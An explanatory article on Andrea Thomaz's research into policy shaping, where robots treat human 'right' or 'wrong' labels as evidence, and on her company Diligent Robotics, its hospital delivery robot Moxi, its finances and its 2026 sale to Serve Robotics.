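A robot that asks "is this right?" also needs a way to use the answer. In Sophie's Kitchen, the game from Thomaz's doctorate, the learner added people's feedback to its reward. This requires setting how much praise counts relative to success, and no one knows how many points a "good job" is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) removed that requirement. Its method, which Thomaz developed with Charles Isbell and three other Georgia Tech colleagues, treats a label of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best.

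Let $C$ be the probability that any one label is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels an action has received in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Suppose the teacher is correct 80% of the time and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. With two more "wrong" labels than "right", it is about 0.06. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5. If $C$ is 0.2, the teacher is usually wrong, so the learner should treat each label as evidence for the opposite.

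Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one right action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. They scored each action $a$ as

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_j}$$

and multiplied that score by the learner's own estimate, from experience, of the chance that the action is best. Imagine a game character that can either wait or jump. Its experience gives jumping a 70% chance of being the better choice, but waiting has two net "right" labels from a teacher with $C = 0.8$. The scores are 0.64 for waiting and 0.04 for jumping. Multiplying by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.192 and 0.028, so the character should now wait with a probability of about 87%. As it gains experience its own estimate becomes more certain, and a few mistaken labels matter less.

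The researchers tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher so they could control how often it gave labels and how often it was wrong. They compared policy shaping with three methods that first turned labels into numerical rewards. Policy shaping performed best in six of eight tests. One of the other methods did clearly better in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, and very slightly better in Frogger when labels were correct but rare. In a larger version of Frogger, policy shaping still helped, while the other three methods needed retuning and had almost no effect.

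The learner also needs a value for $C$, but a real teacher's reliability is unknown. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner used 0.55, it nearly ignored the teacher and lost most of the benefit. Assuming perfect reliability sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warned that overconfidence could leave a learner with a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting labels still turns feedback into values. This is true in a sense, but the count only measures the strength of the evidence. The method never adds the count to the game's points, so no one has to decide how many points a label is worth.

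Two years later, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad. The learner treated their marks as 70% reliable. On one board it averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with people. On another board the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

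People did better because the simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and marked other winning moves as wrong. Assuming one right action per state was therefore a poor model of how people judge, and Cederborg and colleagues dropped that assumption from the learner's calculation.

They also found a gap in the method, which learns nothing from silence. On average, people gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. The learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people it would take silence to mean it could have done better. But most of the recorded moves were better than random ones, so a bias towards approval would have helped anyway.

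Another assumption is that a teacher's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledged that someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. In the example above, if the second label only repeats the teacher's first opinion, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.8 instead of rising to 0.94. A teacher who keeps making the same mistake could therefore make the learner very confident in the wrong answer.

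The most serious objection, from MacGlashan and colleagues, is that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. If a teacher praises a move early in training and criticises it later, the two labels cancel out in policy shaping, although both were reasonable when the teacher gave them. The 2015 experiment could not test this because its teachers judged recordings and never saw a learner respond to their feedback.

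In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) used "policy shaping" for a family of methods in which advice acts directly on the policy, including MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm. They also credited Thomaz's thesis with popularizing the term "guidance" in the field.

### The work in Austin

Thomaz kept the lab's name and research programme when she moved to UT Austin. The Socially Intelligent Machines Lab there described its aim as robots that can adapt their skills by learning from the people who use them. She also continued to work with people at Georgia Tech. In *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, for example, she, Kalesha Bullard and Sonia Chernova studied a more direct alternative to feature questions, letting users choose which features a robot should use to recognise the objects in a task.

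Najar and Chetouani cite a 2016 study in which Chu and her colleagues moved a robot's arm by hand to guide its exploration of what it could do with objects, much as people had guided Junior by choosing where to put things. In 2018 Chu, Thomaz and two others published a method for changing a task a robot already knows by giving it corrective demonstrations.

Taylor Kessler Faulkner worked with Thomaz on policy shaping. The original method keeps a separate count of labels for every state, which works on a small game board. But a real robot's joints and surroundings vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state, and most counts would stay at zero. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from labelled situations to similar ones. Like the original, their method treats a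 label as uncertain evidence of whether an action was right. On average, it matched or beat the comparison methods in simulations, but they did not test it on a robot.

A 2019 paper by Kessler Faulkner, Thomaz and three colleagues, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, combined the lab's work on questions with its work on unreliable feedback. A robot learned a stacking task by itself while a person judged its actions as good or bad. In one version the person decided when to comment, and in two others the algorithm decided when to ask. In their August 2026 review of how people teach robots, Dallas and colleagues grouped the experiment with two other studies in which robots learned continuously and people stepped in at particular moments. They concluded that the timing of human help seemed to matter more than the amount. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three studies,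 which also used different kinds of help, but it agrees with Cakmak's earlier finding with Simon that people are willing to answer a robot's questions and quickly notice when an answer would be wasted.

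## Diligent Robotics: taking the robot into hospitals

Thomaz started Diligent Robotics with Vivian Chu, who had trained in her Georgia Tech lab. Published founding dates differ because the company took shape in stages. It began as a Texas limited liability company on 20 November 2015, according to the audited accounts that Serve Robotics filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026. Thomaz became a professor in Austin shortly afterwards. The company received its first small-business grant from the National Science Foundation in 2016. On 30 November 2017 it became a Delaware corporation, the usual legal form for American start-ups seeking outside investors, and Diligent counts its age from that year.

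When Serve Robotics (2026) announced that it would buy Diligent, it described the founders' aim as building socially intelligent robot assistants that make human labour more productive. Thomaz said in the same announcement that they founded the company "to help healthcare teams do more with their limited resources". Hospitals have plenty of work that a robot can do without touching a patient, such as carrying medicines, samples and supplies between departments. This work also suits a machine with limited skills because the same errands recur every day in the same corridors, whereas the household robots of Thomaz's early research would face different jobs in every home.

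### What Moxi does

Diligent limits Moxi to tasks that do not involve patients. The robot's one arm lets it open doors and operate lifts, according to *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics* (Wessling, 2026). This ability to both move around and handle things is called mobile manipulation. A delivery robot without an arm can use only doors that open automatically and lifts that it can control electronically. Diligent says that hospitals do not need to change their buildings for Moxi.

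People still help Moxi, though Diligent has published little about how often. The company counts "autonomous deliveries" without giving the share in which a person stepped in. Its accounts include the wages of staff in "robot services", "field services" and a "remote operating center" among the direct costs of serving hospitals. The accounts don't describe the remote staff's work, but they most likely watch over the fleet and help robots that get stuck. In August 2026 Diligent Robotics (2026) promised that a new version, Moxi 2.0, would resolve more situations by itself, which implies that the first version sometimes needed help. The new robot's safety and navigation software runs on board, and it can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi, so remote staff are not steering it all the way.

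Most hospitals pay for Moxi as a service rather than buying it. Some contracts charge for the hours a robot is available on site, some charge for the hours it spends on tasks, and others charge a fixed annual fee. In January 2026, Serve said Diligent had nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities and had completed more than 1.25 million deliveries. Serve expected each hospital to bring in between $200,000 and $400,000 a year. Diligent's 2025 revenue of $9.0 million is consistent with that estimate.

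### What hospitals get from it

Omkar Kulkarni, the chief innovation officer of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, has given the most detailed figures of any customer. Kulkarni said Moxi had made more than 40,000 deliveries there, saving staff over 16,000 hours of carrying things. The hospital had gone from two robots to three, and its use of them grew by more than 10% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from a satisfied customer quoted in Diligent's own announcement of Moxi 2.0, not from an independent study.

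These figures also work out to 24 minutes saved per delivery, which is a long time for one errand. Kulkarni did not explain how the hospital calculated the saving. If it counted the time Moxi took, the figure is probably too high, because Moxi may well be slower than a nurse in a hurry. A nurse can also combine two errands in one trip, and staff spend some time loading and unloading the robot. Diligent's larger claim, that Moxi has saved hospital staff hundreds of thousands of hours, has the same weakness. A convincing test would compare how nurses spent their shifts on similar wards with and without the robot.

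Contract renewals are better evidence that hospitals find Moxi useful, because they cost the hospital money. In its second-quarter results, Serve Robotics (2026) reported seven multiyear extensions and two new hospitals in the first half of 2026. Serve did not say how many hospitals had left, and Diligent's published total was "over 25" in both January and August.

However, these customers paid less than it cost to serve them. In 2025 Diligent spent $10.4 million providing the service, $1.4 million more than it earned, not counting research, sales or administration. The renewals therefore show that hospitals want Moxi at a price below cost, but not that they would pay enough to support the company.

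### Running out of money

Diligent had raised over $100 million by the time of the sale, according to Serve. The accounts support this figure. They list the investors' preferred stock, which has a claim on the proceeds of a sale before ordinary shares, at $106.2 million at the end of 2025. Some descriptions of the company give a lower figure of over $75 million, which is probably older, since the preferred stock already stood at $91.2 million at the end of 2024.

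Later investors paid much less per share than earlier ones. The issue prices implied by the accounts are about $4.81 for the main Series B shares, $1.70 for the next round and $0.89 for the 2025 round. Investors in the 2025 round also got the right to twice their money back in a sale of the company, ahead of ordinary shareholders.

In May 2025 Diligent borrowed $10 million from the lender Eastward at 13.25% interest. Eastward offered another $5 million if, among other conditions, Diligent reached $20 million in annual revenue by March 2026 and kept a gross margin of at least 30% for two quarters running. The company ended 2025 with less than half that revenue and a negative margin. It lost $22.7 million that year and had $1.05 million in cash at the end of it, which put it in default because the loan required it to hold at least $2 million.

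On Christmas Eve 2025, Diligent arranged bridge loans, short-term borrowing to last until a larger deal. Of the first $1.1 million, $600,000 came from company insiders, including Chu. Lenders would receive double their money if someone bought the company within weeks. Diligent had a working product and loyal customers, but according to the accounts, its losses raised "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business, and the sale to Serve removed this doubt.

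### The sale to Serve

Serve, whose sidewalk robots deliver restaurant meals, separated from Uber in 2021 and had deployed about 2,000 robots by the time it bought Diligent. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Wessling that he wanted to take Serve's robots indoors and into work that needs an arm. He also hoped that Serve's experience growing from 100 robots to 2,000 in a year would help Diligent do the same. Kashani wrote in *Welcoming Diligent Robotics* that the goal is for both kinds of robot eventually to share navigation software and learn from the same data.

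The companies signed the agreement on 19 January 2026, announced it the next day and completed the deal on 27 January. Diligent became a subsidiary of Serve, with Thomaz still in charge.

The announced price was $29.0 million in Serve shares, less Diligent's net debt and other adjustments. Up to $5.3 million of this was an earn-out, a payment that depends on meeting agreed targets later. Wessling described the earn-out as additional to the $29 million, but the accounts filed in April make clear that the $29 million includes it. They also show that the debt adjustment turned a sale for shares into one mostly for cash:

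| Part of the price | Preliminary value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $20.1 million |
| Serve shares issued at closing | $2.5 million |
| Estimated value of the earn-out | $3.1 million |
| Total | $25.7 million |

Almost all the cash probably went to creditors. Repaying Eastward took $11.0 million, and repaying the bridge loans took $4.0 million. Diligent also owed Zebra Technologies $5.0 million under a deal that ended a 2023 manufacturing agreement and gave Diligent some of Zebra's equipment inventory and a licence to its software. Together these come to $20.1 million.

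That left very little for shareholders. Preferred shareholders received the Serve shares, worth about 2.4% of their stake's value in the accounts, plus a claim on the earn-out. The number of Serve shares is uncertain. Serve valued 197,472 shares at $12.77 each, but Diligent's notes in the same filing list 32,835 as issued at closing. Shares held back in escrow may explain the difference.

Holders of common stock, options and warrants got nothing. Founders usually hold common stock, but the accounts do not list individual holdings or show what Thomaz received from the sale. Employees who stayed held 1.32 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that normally depend on remaining in the job. At the closing price these units were worth about $16.8 million, far more than the shares that went to investors.

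### Moxi 2.0 and who teaches the robot

Diligent began sending Moxi 2.0 to hospitals in August 2026. The company says the new robot has ten times the computing power of the old one and interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster. It can run for up to nine hours at a time and 18 hours a day, and it has new sensors and redesigned storage drawers.

It also introduced what Diligent calls a World Model. In robotics this usually means a model that learns from recorded experience to predict how a robot's surroundings will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. A robot approaching a busy junction could use such a model to predict where a trolley will be in two seconds and decide whether to pass or wait. Diligent trains its model on Amazon's cloud computers with data from the whole fleet, then sends the improvements to the robots as software updates. The updated robots record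 data for the next round of training. The announcement includes no test of the model's predictions and no comparison of deliveries with and without it, so it is too early to judge how much the model helps.

This way of learning is quite different from the one Thomaz studied, in which an untrained person taught a single robot. The only training described in Diligent's January 2026 announcement was done by engineers, who trained and tested Moxi in NVIDIA's simulation software and drew on data from robots in use. The announcement still described the robots as having "human-guided learning capabilities", which suggests that hospital staff might teach Moxi in a way similar to the one Thomaz studied. By August the company had replaced that phrase with "human-centered robotics" in its standard description of itself.

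Hospital staff influence the robot by giving feedback to Diligent's design team, not by teaching the robot themselves. Comments from nurses and pharmacy teams led Diligent to redesign the robot's handles, for example. Diligent's engineers appear to choose the training data and define the tasks on the hospital's behalf, so the robot still depends on the experts Thomaz had hoped to do without in her thesis.

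A hospital supplier has good reasons to work this way. Nurses have little time to give lessons, and the errands are similar enough that one improvement can help every customer. It is also risky to try out a lesson that may be wrong on a robot that carries medicines. Thomaz's research on how people teach robots would matter more if hospitals wanted Moxi to do tasks that Diligent's engineers had not foreseen.

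### Serve's difficult year

In November 2025, Serve Robotics (2025) projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in 2026. In July 2026, S&P Global (2026) still reported a revenue forecast of $26 million. On 6 August, Serve cut its forecast to between $9 million and $10 million because of lower delivery volumes through Uber Eats. It described hospital revenue as steady and in line with expectations.

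Sanders (2026) reported in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* that third-quarter revenue was $2.8 million, more than four times that of a year earlier but below the second quarter's $3.2 million, and that Serve lost $59.2 million. Serve raised its forecast for the year to $12 million. Sanders put its share price at $3.22 on 6 November, even after it rose nearly 40% that day. At that price, the employees' stock units would be worth about $4.2 million, a quarter of their value at the sale.

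Serve's growth looks larger than it is because the figures include Diligent, which it did not own in 2025. That year Diligent had revenue of $9.0 million and Serve had $2.7 million, a total of $11.7 million, so the 2026 forecast of $12 million implies almost no growth for the combined business. Serve does not publish Diligent's revenue separately, so it is unclear how much of the total now comes from hospitals.

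The purchase has at least replaced a lender in default with an owner that still had more than $198 million in cash and securities at the end of September. Diligent's future now depends on how long Serve will pay for a hospital service that lost money when Diligent was independent. Thomaz was still chief executive when Moxi 2.0 came out on 17 August, and there was no sign of a successor by early December.

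### Her views on robots at work

Thomaz describes Moxi as an assistant that runs errands so that people can concentrate on care. At the time of the sale, she said that joining Serve would advance "a people-plus-robots model that prioritizes human impact". Moxi's design is consistent with this, since the robot fetches and carries while nurses look after patients.

Thomaz has said that the first Moxi "often had to move conservatively" to stay safe around the fast-moving people, doors and carts in hospital corridors. A cautious robot makes fewer deliveries and may get in the way when it stops. She expects better sensors and faster computing to let Moxi 2.0 move with more confidence "without compromising safety". This is plausible because a robot that detects a person sooner has more time to slow down. But the safety gain could disappear if Diligent uses all of it to raise the robot's speed.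 The company published figures for computing power and battery life with the new robot, but none for collisions, near misses or emergency stops, which a hospital would need to check her claim.

The main objection to her view of robots as helpers is that a hospital can use the time they save to give each nurse more patients or to employ fewer people, instead of letting nurses spend longer with each patient. The threat to jobs is greatest for porters, couriers and pharmacy assistants, because carrying things is a large part of their work rather than a distraction from it. Thomaz's aim of helping teams "do more with their limited resources" is compatible with any of these outcomes.

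Her answer is the people-plus-robots model, in which the robot supports a team and does not replace it. Kulkarni made a similar case for the hospital, saying that nursing leaders and the pharmacy team valued technology that let staff "work at the top of their skill set". That is a reasonable reply for nurses, whose most valuable skills have nothing to do with delivering supplies. It is less reassuring for porters, and even for nurses the benefit depends on the hospital's staffing decisions, which Diligent does not control.
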